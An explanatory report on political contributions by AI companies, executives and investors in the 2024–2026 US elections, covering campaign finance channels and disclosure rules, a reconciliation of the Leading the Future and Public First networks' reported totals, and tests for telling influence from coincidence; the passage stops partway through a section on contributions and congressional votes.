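# Campaign Contributions by AI Industry Leaders and Their Effects on AI Policy

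## What AI leaders may give and what they must disclose

Contributions to American politics by AI companies and their founders, executives and investors became large in late 2024, when the industry turned to Donald Trump's incoming administration. The giving spread to congressional and state legislative races before the November 2026 elections. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules on political money, counts more than $180 million that AI developers and a handful of individuals gave to the industry's own political groups ahead of that vote.

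AI donors disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025, favours light regulation and one national standard for AI. Its rival, Public First, is backed by the AI company Anthropic and its chief executive, and favours stronger safeguards. Any claim that either side's money changed a decision has to start from what the public can see of that money, which depends heavily on how the donor chose to give it.

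### Who counts as an AI industry leader

The Campaign Legal Center focuses on the companies, executives and investors with a direct stake in how government regulates AI, which is a workable definition of AI industry leaders. It includes developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns Elon Musk's xAI), the chip maker Nvidia, and Palantir, which builds AI systems for companies and government agencies. It also includes venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, and the people who run or own any of these companies. It does not include a staff engineer who gives $50 to a candidate.

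A contribution from an AI industry leader may have little to do with AI, since Musk also has rocket and car businesses and Andreessen Horowitz also invests in cryptocurrency. The distinction between a company and its owners also matters legally, because an executive can make contributions that the company is barred from making.

### Contributions, independent expenditures and lobbying

A cheque to a senator's campaign is a contribution. A television advertisement urging voters to re-elect her is an independent expenditure if the buyer did not work on it with her campaign or party. The Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2016), which publishes federal campaign finance reports and enforces the rules, defines an independent expenditure as spending that expressly calls for the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate, without cooperation or consultation with the candidate's side. A company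 that sends someone to the senator's office to argue about a bill is lobbying.

Lobbying has separate disclosure requirements. Nossaman's *Navigating 2026 Compliance* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists a quarterly report on lobbying activity and a twice-yearly report on federal contributions by lobbyists and their employers. A company can therefore appear prominently in lobbying records without appearing in campaign finance records.

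### How the courts opened unlimited spending

Two rulings from 2010 explain why the sums are so large. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on corporations and unions using their own funds for independent expenditures. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court held that the government could not limit contributions to super PACs, the committees that make only independent expenditures. As the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) stresses, neither ruling changed the ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates, which dates from 1907. In 2014, *McCutcheon v. FEC* removed the cap on one person's total giving to candidates, parties and ordinary political committees ($123,200 for the 2013–14 cycle) but left the limits on giving to each recipient in place.

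On 30 June 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Court also struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates, overruling a 2001 decision. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the majority accepted only one ground for restricting campaign money, preventing quid pro quo corruption (money in exchange for an official act) or its appearance, and rejected "undue influence" as a ground. On this view, if a donor wins a lawmaker's sympathy without striking a bargain, Congress may not restrict that.

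The ruling lets a party plan its advertising with a candidate and pay for as much of it as it likes. It did not raise the amount anyone may give to a party, as the law firm Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* points out. A gift that the donor directs to a particular candidate also still counts toward the donor's limit for that candidate. Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect parties to become more attractive to donors, but they also expect super PACs and nonprofits to stay popular.

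### The channels and their limits

An individual may give a federal candidate up to $3,500 directly per election, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The primary and the general election count separately, so the practical maximum is $7,000 per candidate. A company may not give a candidate money from its own funds, but it can set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary contributions and may usually give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the disclosure rule, once a donor has given a committee more than $200, the public record shows the donor's name, employer, occupation and ZIP code.

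An individual may give up to $1,063,200 a year to each party's national committees. That total consists of $44,300 to each of the party's three committees and $132,900 to each of seven special accounts that those committees keep for conventions, buildings and legal costs. Joint fundraising committees let a party and its candidates raise money together, so a donor need not write a separate cheque to each recipient.

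Super PACs may accept unlimited contributions, including from companies, but a separate statute bars federal contractors from contributing, which matters for AI firms that sell to the government. Super PACs must disclose their donors to the FEC and, under the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs*, cannot make contributions themselves. Leading the Future, for example, can spend any amount on advertising for a House candidate but cannot give money to her campaign.

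Nondisclosing nonprofits, mostly "social welfare" groups under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, may also take unlimited sums. They generally need not name their donors because federal election law does not treat them as political committees. Since May 2020 they have not had to name donors to the IRS in their annual returns, although they must keep the records. However, a nonprofit that makes independent expenditures itself must report people who gave more than $200 to further such spending, and a court ruling that took effect in 2018 broadened this requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service, donors who fund advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election but do not tell people how to vote can still go undisclosed in some cases.

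A nonprofit can also pass money to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as the donor. The Nation (2026) reports that, outside the AI industry, the American Israel Public Affairs Committee gave $30 million to its own super PAC in the 2026 cycle without disclosing who had supplied the money. The FEC's database may therefore give the exact amount of a contribution without identifying the original donor.

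Inaugural committees pay for the ceremony and parties when a president takes office. According to the FEC's *Inaugural committee reports*, they may accept donations of any size, including from corporations, but not from foreign nationals. They must report every donor of $200 or more by the 90th day after the ceremony. Some presidents have set their own limits, such as George W. Bush's $250,000 and Barack Obama's $50,000 in 2009. Trump set none for 2025 and raised over $232 million, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The Impact of Big Money and Secret Spending on Trump’s Second Inauguration*. Disclosure was patchy. For example, the donor list includes a $250,000 gift from an "Axe Capital", whose address was a UPS store.

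Committees that work only in state elections answer to state law, and the limits and deadlines vary by state. They file with state agencies, so anyone who searches only the federal database will miss their spending. Thompson 2026's *Chapter 12* explains that in California, a committee may spend without limit for or against a candidate as long as it does not coordinate with any candidate. Coordinated spending counts as a contribution, which is strictly limited.

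Donations for the ballroom that Trump is adding to the White House are not election contributions, so contribution limits and FEC reporting do not apply. Donors give through the Trust for the National Mall, a charity that does not have to publish its donors' names. In October 2025 the White House released a list of donors that included several large technology companies, but it did not disclose the amounts.

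### When the reports fall due

In an election year, a PAC or super PAC may choose to report monthly or quarterly. Monthly filers report by the 20th of the following month until October, when two special reports replace the monthly ones, according to the FEC's *2026 Monthly reports*. The pre-election report was due on 22 October 2026 and covered money received up to 14 October, and the second was due on 3 December. Candidates file quarterly, by the 15th of April, July and October, and file the same two reports around the general election, according to the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports*.

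Spending becomes public much sooner than donations do. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee must report within 48 hours once its independent spending on a race reaches $10,000. In the last weeks before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Companies, nonprofits and individuals who buy independent advertising directly face the same deadlines, according to the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5*. These reports show which candidate a super PAC is helping or attacking and how much it is spending, but not who gave it the money.

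### An enforcement agency without a quorum

The FEC has six seats and needs four votes to open an enforcement case, issue a rule or answer a formal request for advice. Garrett (2025), in *Federal Election Commission*, describes how it lost the ability to do these things. One Republican commissioner left in January 2025 to work for Vice President Vance. At the end of that month, Trump dismissed the Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, who disputes that this was legal. Another Republican resigned on 30 April, leaving three commissioners. Another resignation in October left two, both Democrats.

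The FEC's lack of a quorum outlasted the 2026 campaign. On the first anniversary of the lapse, FEC chair Shana Broussard wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026) that six commissioners would be best, "but we'll take four." Trump had nominated two Republicans in February 2026, but their nominations sat largely idle until after the midterms, and a Senate committee advanced them on a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December. By then, the agency had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, with roughly a third nearing the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

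The law stayed in force while the FEC lacked a quorum, and the Justice Department could still prosecute crimes. FEC staff also kept publishing reports and flagging excessive contributions, so the disclosed figures remain usable. The lapse mainly left unpoliced the conduct that cannot be detected from filings, such as quiet coordination between a super PAC and a campaign. Leading the Future started four months after the quorum lapsed, and both it and its rival operated for the entire midterm campaign while the FEC could not penalise them.

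### One million dollars, seven ways

Suppose a founder of an AI company has $1 million to give on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the general election, and has given nothing else that year. In the inaugural row, the founder gives in December 2024 instead, because there was no inauguration in 2026.

| Channel | How much of the $1 million fits | What the public learns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | $3,500 each for the general election, so it takes 285 campaigns to absorb $997,500 | The founder's name and each amount | Within 48 hours, in special notices; again on 3 December |
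| National party | All of it, across ten accounts | Name and amounts | 3 December |
| Super PAC | All of it | Name and amount | 3 December |
| Nondisclosing nonprofit | All of it | Usually nothing about the founder; perhaps the nonprofit's name, if it funds a super PAC | For the founder, usually never |
| Inaugural committee | All of it | Name, address, amount and date | By 20 April 2025 |
| State committee in California | All of it, if the committee spends only independently | Name and amount, in state records | On the state's timetable |
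| White House ballroom | All of it | Whatever the donor, the charity or the White House releases | No fixed date |

The first and third rows differ because campaigns must report any contribution of $1,000 or more within 48 hours if it arrives in the final weeks, while super PACs have no such duty. A $3,500 cheque to a candidate would therefore have been public by 22 October, but a $1 million cheque to a super PAC would not have been public until a month after the election. The FEC's *General election report notice for monthly filing PACs and parties (2026)* shows that everything received from 15 October to 23 November went into the December report. Donors and their lawyers know these dates well. If the founder had given to the super PAC a week earlier, voters could have read about it before election day.

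A company, unlike its founder, could not make the contributions in the first two rows, but it could make the rest, subject to the ban on contributions by contractors. A new president can sign orders for three months before the inaugural committee has to disclose its full list of donors.

### The decisions at stake

Three sets of government decisions give these donors a reason to spend. The broadest is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress could replace the states' AI rules with one national standard, strict or loose, or simply forbid the states to regulate AI, and the White House can push for preemption too. State legislatures and governors, notably in California and New York, decide whether to enact AI safety laws that bind the largest developers, and how much to weaken the bills first. The president and the Commerce Department mostly decide export controls,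 the federal rules on which countries may buy advanced AI chips. The industry is divided on these controls because Nvidia earns money from foreign sales that Anthropic wants the government to restrict.

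## Building the record of who gave what

A large gift to an AI election group often appears in public records twice, once when the donor pays a committee and again when that committee passes the money to another. The groups' announcements may also include money that nobody has paid yet. A reliable record lists each gift once, when the donor first pays a committee, and links it to a person or company.

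### Reading a committee's accounts

The FEC's website has a page for every federal committee, with a financial summary and lists of transactions. Schedule A lists money received, Schedule B lists money paid out, and Schedule E lists independent expenditures. To find out who funds a super PAC, a reader can sort its Schedule A by amount and look at the top names. If a top name is another committee, the reader can check that committee's Schedule A in the same way, and repeat this until reaching a person, a company or a nonprofit that keeps its donors private.

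Total receipts, the headline figure on each page, can exceed what donors gave because they include items such as interest and refunds from suppliers. For example, the FEC's *American Priorities (AP)* page lists receipts of $6,324,287 but contributions of $6,232,232. Refunds of operating costs make up the difference.

A committee's periodic reports also have to balance. MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, filed its post-election report on 3 December. The *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) starts with $164.3 million on 15 October, adds $9.9 million in receipts and subtracts $170.7 million in payments, leaving $3.5 million on 23 November. The same arithmetic reveals several errors in published totals of AI money.

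Independent trackers automate much of this work. According to its *About This Tracker*, the AI news publication Transformer downloads FEC filings every six hours, groups committees that share funding into networks, and matches donors to AI companies by the employer they list. Citation Needed runs a similar site, and PaidForPolitics' *Late money* updates its list of outside spending every 15 minutes.

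Matching donors by employer misses some people. Transformer's *Leading the Future* page lists OpenAI as the employer of Greg Brockman, the company's president. His wife Anna gave the same amount, but her entry shows only that the committee had asked for the information. A search for OpenAI employees would find only half of the couple's $25 million.

### How the two networks move money

Leading the Future collects most of its money in a lead super PAC, which then pays affiliated groups to advertise. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes how the money reaches Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and American Mission, which targets Republicans. The lead super PAC has also paid a state committee called American Mission Florida. The network includes a nonprofit, Build American AI.

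Two early backers gave directly to the lead committee's arms, so they do not appear in a search of the committee's own donors. Ron Conway, a San Francisco venture capitalist, gave $500,000 to Think Big. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission through his company, as NOTUS (2026) reported from the filings.

Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors, funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values, and the bipartisan Public First. Former members of Congress run the two partisan PACs, Brad Carson the Democratic one and Chris Stewart the Republican one. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in early 2026 and another $20 million in July, for the $40 million total that Koltai reports.

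Transfers between committees can easily inflate a total. Up to 30 September 2026, the three super PACs raised $4.91 million (Transformer's *Public First*), $20.74 million (Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*) and $8.41 million (Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*), or $34.06 million together. But Public First passed $4.35 million to the other two, so only about $29.7 million came from outside the three committees. Public First Action supplied $24.3 million of that. Most of the rest came from individuals, especially Anthropic employees, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC outside its own network that backs Scott Wiener, a California politician who has long worked on AI safety.

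### Newer groups with no named donors

Two groups that entered the 2026 campaign later have not disclosed any donors. One is the Innovation Council, which Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched in March. It planned to spend $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Some people saw the group as a remedy for Leading the Future's support for Democrats, which the White House disliked.

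Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported that it found no sign of election spending in federal or state records. An officer of the group's nonprofit had filed to dissolve it on 29 April and withdrawn the filing 11 minutes later. The next day he closed a PAC that had listed the same website. A spokesperson said that reports of the group's spending and structure were still accurate and that its plans had never involved that PAC. Because the group is a nondisclosing nonprofit, the lack of recorded spending does not show that it had no money. But its $100 million was a plan and does not belong in a total of gifts.

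Building the Future belongs to the Leading the Future network and supports candidates who favour data centres. It began advertising in October. Transformer's *Building the Future* lists $2.51 million in spending, all of it for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. It lists no donations up to 30 September, so the money must have arrived after that date.

Smaller groups on the safety side do disclose some donations. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, reported $1.65 million in new donations in mid-October.

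### Altman's cheques and earlier AI donors

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is not among Leading the Future's disclosed donors. His gifts to candidates are small because the law caps them, and until 2024 they went mostly to Democrats. Massoglia (2025) writes in *Money in Politics Roundup* that Altman gave six-figure sums to support Joe Biden's 2020 campaign and Senate Democrats. In October 2024 he gave the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn $3,300 each, then the legal maximum. In 2025 he gave the maximum to at least four more Republicans in Congress. He also reportedly hosted a fundraiser in March 2025 for Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat. FEC reports list guests' cheques from such events but usually not the host's role, so they understate his help to Warner.

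Before 2025, people with a stake in AI mostly gave for other reasons. In the 2022 elections, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and an early investor in Anthropic, gave about $27 million to Protect Our Future, a super PAC that backed Democrats in primaries and campaigned on preventing pandemics. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $70 million to cryptocurrency super PACs such as Fairshake in the 2024 cycle, according to Massoglia, and $7 million to a group supporting Trump. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure of separate arms for each party, and the two groups share a strategist. The Brockmans had no history of giving on anything like this scale.

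### The gifts

The dates of the largest gifts come from two Citation Needed tracker pages, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The table omits transfers between committees in the same network because they are not new money.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million, in two equal gifts | 22 August 2025 and 11 February 2026 | Citation Needed |
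| Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million, in two equal gifts | 22 August 2025 and 11 February 2026 | Citation Needed |
| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 | Citation Needed |
| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 | Citation Needed |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 | 2025 | Transformer; NOTUS |
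| Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 | 21 October 2025 | Citation Needed |
| Joe Lonsdale, through Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 | Second half of 2025 | NOTUS |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million, in two equal gifts | Early 2026 and July 2026 | Koltai |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | 4 May 2026 | Citation Needed |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First | $2,154,900 | 8–22 June 2026 | Citation Needed |
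| Sam Altman | Groups supporting Biden and Senate Democrats | Six-figure sums | 2020 campaign and other years before 2024 | Massoglia |
| Sam Altman | Cruz and Blackburn (Republicans) | $3,300 each | October 2024 | Massoglia |
| Sam Altman | Senators Thom Tillis and Mike Rounds, Representatives Brett Guthrie and Darin LaHood (Republicans) | Legal maximum each | 2025 | Massoglia |
| Not disclosed | Innovation Council | $100 million planned, no gifts disclosed | Announced March 2026 | Transformer |
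| Not disclosed | Building the Future | No gifts disclosed up to 30 September 2026 | October 2026 or later | Transformer |

Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, the largest of the five employee gifts. Citation Needed groups these gifts under Anthropic's name, but the employees gave them personally. The company gave its own $40 million to the nonprofit.

### The $125 million that was mostly not in the account

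In January 2026 the super PAC Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. Its own filing for 2025 showed that it had raised $50.3 million.

The other federal committees account for very little of the gap. Think Big reported raising $5.5 million and American Mission $5.25 million, but $10 million of the combined total came from Leading the Future. Only the gifts from Conway and Lonsdale were new money, and they bring the federal total to about $51 million.

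Unpaid pledges probably explain most of the gap. In October 2025, Massoglia reported that Andreessen and Horowitz had pledged $50 million and the Brockmans another $50 million. By the end of the year, each pair had paid half. If the network counted the unpaid $50 million as raised, its total would be $101 million. The remaining $24 million could have gone to groups that do not report to the FEC, such as Build American AI.

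The announced cash balance fits this explanation. If the network had received the full $125 million and had $70 million left, it must have spent $55 million in under five months. Its federal committees had spent almost nothing outside the network and still held $49.6 million of their $51 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The affiliates outside the FEC's reach would therefore have had to spend more than $50 million. If $50 million of the total was unpaid pledges, the whole network would have spent only about $5 million.

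Andreessen and Horowitz paid the other half of their pledge, $25 million, to the super PAC in February 2026, which Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported when the filing came out in April. Yet in the network's next announcement, its total rose only to "more than $140 million", according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The January figure had apparently already included some of this money. The Brockmans never paid the other half of their pledge, because Greg Brockman decided against a second gift.

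The Campaign Legal Center (2026) reached almost the same total by a different mistake. Its complaint to the FEC lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, $25 million from the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity. These add up to $125.1 million, but the super PAC had received only $75.54 million by the end of March. The firm's $50 million must be the founders' $50 million counted again. The likely cause is an FEC rule that requires a firm taxed as a partnership to attribute its contributions to its owners, so the firm and its owners can both appear on Schedule A for the same payment.

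In November, after later filings, Koltai still cited $125 million as the total shown in FEC records, although Leading the Future had reported no new donations in the third quarter.

Adding up the committees' receipts in autumn 2026 also gives a total close to $125 million. Transformer's *Think Big* lists $25.03 million raised by that committee by 14 October, including $24.5 million from Leading the Future. American Mission had received at least $20.25 million, including $20 million from Leading the Future. Adding Leading the Future's own $75.54 million brings the total to about $121 million. But this counts the $44.5 million it transferred to the other two committees twice, so outside donors had given about $76 million.

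### Balancing Leading the Future's account

The lead super PAC's account from its launch to 31 March 2026 can be rebuilt almost completely from its large gifts and transfers.

| Item | Amount, in millions |
|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz | $50.00 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25.00 |
| Perplexity | $0.10 |
| Other receipts | $0.44 |
| **Total raised** | **$75.54** |
| Paid to Think Big | $10.00 |
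| Paid to American Mission | $10.00 |
| Paid to American Mission Florida | $3.00 |
| All other payments | $1.39 |
| **Total spent** | **$24.39** |
| **Cash left** | **$51.14** |

Subtracting the rounded totals gives $51.15 million, which is off by $0.01 million because of rounding. The $0.44 million in other receipts is probably mostly interest, which a balance this large would earn within months.

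The account also casts doubt on a $5 million transfer from Leading the Future to Build American AI that NOTUS reported for 2025. The super PAC raised $50.3 million that year and had $39.3 million left, so it paid out only $11 million. Of that, $10 million went to its two arms, Think Big and American Mission, which NOTUS reported received $5 million each. If Build American AI did receive $5 million, most of it came from somewhere else.

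In the second quarter of 2026, the super PAC paid each arm another $10 million. It ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. By early November it had reported paying out about $52 million since its launch, which implies roughly $24 million was left. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the whole network had $34 million in cash. Both figures could be right if American Mission and the other arms together held about $10 million. Think Big had $1.94 million on 14 October.

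The trackers' donor totals for both networks stop at 14 October or earlier, so they leave out any gifts disclosed in the post-election reports. Their spending figures are more recent. By early December, Citation Needed had counted $37.6 million in independent expenditures by the Leading the Future network, compared with the $28.4 million Hashim and Irwin reported in mid-October. Transformer's figures for Public First's two partisan arms total $26.4 million.

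Trackers make counting errors too. In July, Citation Needed's *Networks* reported that Leading the Future's three main committees had raised $75.8 million. By December the site's total was $80.8 million, although it listed no new donor. It had credited Think Big with raising $5.5 million, of which $5 million appears to be a transfer from Leading the Future. It also listed the network's remaining cash as zero, which cannot be right because the network had raised twice what it spent on advertising. For Jobs and Democracy, the site showed $2.9 million raised and $16 million spent. Transformer's figure of $20.74 million raised is much more plausible, since the committee could hardly have spent five times what it raised.

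### Testing the $180 million figure

The total of more than $180 million that the Campaign Legal Center published in September is harder to reproduce. Outside donors gave $75.85 million to Leading the Future and its arms. Adding Anthropic's $40 million and the $3.15 million that Amodei and his colleagues gave to Public First brings the sum to $119 million, at least $61 million short of the Center's total.

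Meta could account for most of the difference. Massoglia reported that Meta had pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two groups that work on state elections. If the Center had instead repeated its May mistake and counted Andreessen and Horowitz's $50 million twice, the sum would reach only $169 million. The total is therefore plausible if it includes Meta's state committees, but it would then cover much more than spending on congressional races. It also appears to include Anthropic's $40 million, which came with a condition that it not be spent on elections.

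The Center names OpenAI and Altman among the donors behind this total. The money Leading the Future disclosed from OpenAI's leadership came from the Brockmans personally, so a claim that OpenAI itself funded the super PAC would need separate evidence.

### The payments to two Delaware companies

Leading the Future's filings make its donors easier to trace than the firms it pays. In its May complaint, the Campaign Legal Center said that 96.8% of Think Big's spending, or $6,499,447, had gone to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and that 94.4% of American Mission's had gone to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. The complaint gives two amounts for American Mission's payments, $4,152,882 and $4,123,003, but only the lower one matches the percentage.

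Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and used mail-centre addresses in Nevada. Neither had a website. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees. The Center found no other federal committee that had paid Summit Ridge. Summit Ridge's only other known political client was American Mission Florida, which Leading the Future also funds.

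The Center argues that the two companies only pass money on to the firms that do the work, and that the law requires the super PACs to name those firms. It does not have the companies' bank records, and infers that they pass the money on from their timing, addresses and lack of other clients. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they complied with the law. By late October, payments through the Delaware companies had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, and Leading the Future had not answered The Intercept's request for comment. The FEC could not open a case during the campaign because it had no quorum.

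The arrangement mainly makes coordination harder to detect, though it does not hide who gave the money. If a super PAC and a candidate hire the same advertising firm, a watchdog can ask whether the firm shared the candidate's plans with the super PAC, but only if both disclose the firm's name.

### What Anthropic's condition covers

On the other side, much of the money comes from donors the public cannot identify. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic, which Citation Needed describes as the network's chief funder, is the largest known donor, but it had given the nonprofit only its first $20 million by then. If the group's figure is right, donors it has not named supplied up to three quarters of the total. Like Leading the Future's $125 million, the $80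 million is an announced figure and could include pledges.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from using Anthropic's money on elections. Public First Action had paid $24.3 million to its super PACs by 30 September, but it could have made these payments without breaking that condition because it had $60 million from other donors.

Anthropic's gifts could still have increased the election spending indirectly. If they paid for the nonprofit's staff, lobbying and issue advertising, they left more of other donors' money available for the super PACs. Checking this would require the nonprofit's internal budget and an estimate of what it would have spent without Anthropic's gifts.

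## Tests that separate influence from coincidence

Many companies that gave to Donald Trump's inauguration or his White House ballroom later got something they wanted from his administration. In *Trump's Corporate Favor Factory*, Moore (2025) looked for government favours that more than 150 of the top donors had received that year. Such a list is a good source of leads, but it cannot show that the money mattered, because it leaves out companies that gave nothing and got the same favours.

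A contribution influenced a decision if the official would have decided differently without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the evidence has to come from checks on the individual case and from research on similar decisions.

### Checking a single case

The first step is to date both the gift and the decision. A gift can only affect what an official does after learning of it or coming to expect it, so the date of a pledge can matter more than the date of the payment or the FEC report. Andreessen and Horowitz, for example, pledged $50 million to Leading the Future months before they paid the second half. Decisions can have several dates too. If a donor gives after officials have drafted an order but before the president signs it, the gift might explain late changes to the text but not the draft.

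A government decision can benefit a donor without being caused by the donation. Amazon gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later dropped a case accusing the company of discriminating against pregnant workers. According to Quartz, this happened after Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 not to rely on disparate impact analysis, a way of proving discrimination from a policy's effects. The order was not specific to Amazon, so the company might have benefited even if it had not donated.

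An official's earlier votes, speeches and promises show what he or she thought before the contribution. Energy companies gave nearly $1 million to Trump's 2016 campaign, and two months after taking office he approved the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which Barack Obama had halted. But Trump had supported the energy sector since the start of his candidacy. In Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), the economist Jörg Spenkuch says it is unclear whether the money changed Trump's mind. A contribution might still lead a sympathetic official to act sooner or give the donor better terms. Anyone who claims influence therefore has to specify whether the money changed the decision, its timing or its details.

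The recipient must also have had power over the outcome. A House member who receives help from a super PAC has little say over a Commerce Department export licence. The chair of the committee handling a bill can rewrite it or keep it from reaching a vote, so a contribution to the chair could matter even if the chair's own vote was never in doubt.

Comparing those who received favours with those who did not is often the most informative check, but published lists of favours usually omit it. In These Times' *All You Fascists Bound to Lose* reports that, by the count of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, the Trump administration inherited more than 500 enforcement actions against corporations. Agencies halted or dropped at least 126 of them in the first 100 days. The beneficiaries included 21 companies that had given $18 million to the inaugural fund.

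To tell whether those 21 companies got special treatment, we need to know how many donors faced cases. Suppose there were 500 cases and agencies dropped one against each of the 21 companies. If donors had faced 84 of the 500, agencies would have dropped 25% of the donors' cases and 25% of everyone else's. If donors had faced only 30, the rates would be 70% and 22%, a large difference that would need explaining.

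A test of influence should also include cases where donors didn't get the policy they wanted, which receive less attention because they are less newsworthy. Such a case is informative only if the recipient could have delivered what the donor wanted. Some apparent failures may also be partial successes, such as when a bill the donor opposed passed in a weaker form.

Documents, testimony and copied text can provide more direct evidence. An email that ties a vote to a promised contribution would show that the money made the difference. If a bill repeats a passage from a donor's draft, the donor's ideas clearly reached whoever wrote the bill. But this alone does not show that a contribution made the difference, because lobbyists whose clients give no money also supply drafts.

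### When the official already agreed

Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so a favourable decision is weak evidence of influence. In an invented example, officials A and B each receive a large gift from an AI company that wants a rule repealed. A has long favoured repeal and B has long opposed it. Before either official decides, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance for each that the money sways them at all.

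If money does not sway A, the chance that A repeals the rule is 90%, and if it does, the chance is 98%. For B, the chances are 10% and 60%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that money sways A once A has repealed the rule:

(0.20 × 0.98) ÷ (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.21

The observer's estimate has barely moved from 20%. The same calculation for B gives 60%.

| Invented example | Official A, already in favour | Official B, previously opposed |
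|---|---|---|
| Chance of repeal if money does not sway the official | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of repeal if money does sway the official | 98% | 60% |
| Chance that money sways the official, before the decision | 20% | 20% |
| The same chance after a repeal | 21% | 60% |
| The same chance after a refusal to repeal | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that the gift caused the repeal, after a repeal | 2% | 50% |

The values in the last row are lower than the chance that money sways the official because an official who responds to money might have repealed the rule anyway. These values are correct only if a gift never makes repeal less likely. For A, the gift caused about one repeal in 57.

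The problem gets worse when someone collects many such cases. Suppose donors make 100 gifts, 90 to officials like A and ten to officials like B. About 84 repeals follow, but the gifts cause only two or three of them. A reporter could truthfully list 84 donors who got what they wanted. To find the few cases where a gift changed the outcome, the reporter would have to look mainly at officials who changed their position.

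### Four grades of evidence

Each claim that money influenced a decision gets one of four grades.

| Grade | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | A document or testimony ties the money to the decision | An aide testifies that a senator withdrew an amendment because a super PAC had threatened to spend against her (invented) |
| Comparative evidence | Recipients acted differently from similar officials who got nothing, or donors did better than similar non-donors | Among legislators with matching voting records, those whom a super PAC had supported switched sides on a bill more often (invented) |
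| Timing only | A favourable decision followed a gift, and nothing else separates influence from coincidence | Amazon's inaugural gift and the dropped discrimination case |
| Evidence against influence | The official already held that position, non-donors did equally well, or a recipient with power over the outcome decided against the donor | Trump's approval of Keystone XL |

The grade applies to a claim about one decision. There might be direct evidence that a donor got a meeting because of a gift, but only timing to connect the gift to the policy that followed. A grade of "timing only" leaves open whether the money mattered, and it could move up or down if documents emerge or someone makes a proper comparison.

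### Contributions and votes in Congress

If contributions reliably bought policy, companies would presumably give much more. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) updated it. Candidates, parties and political groups raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. By one estimate, $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. Returns like that should have attracted many donors, but 40% of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC, and only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit.

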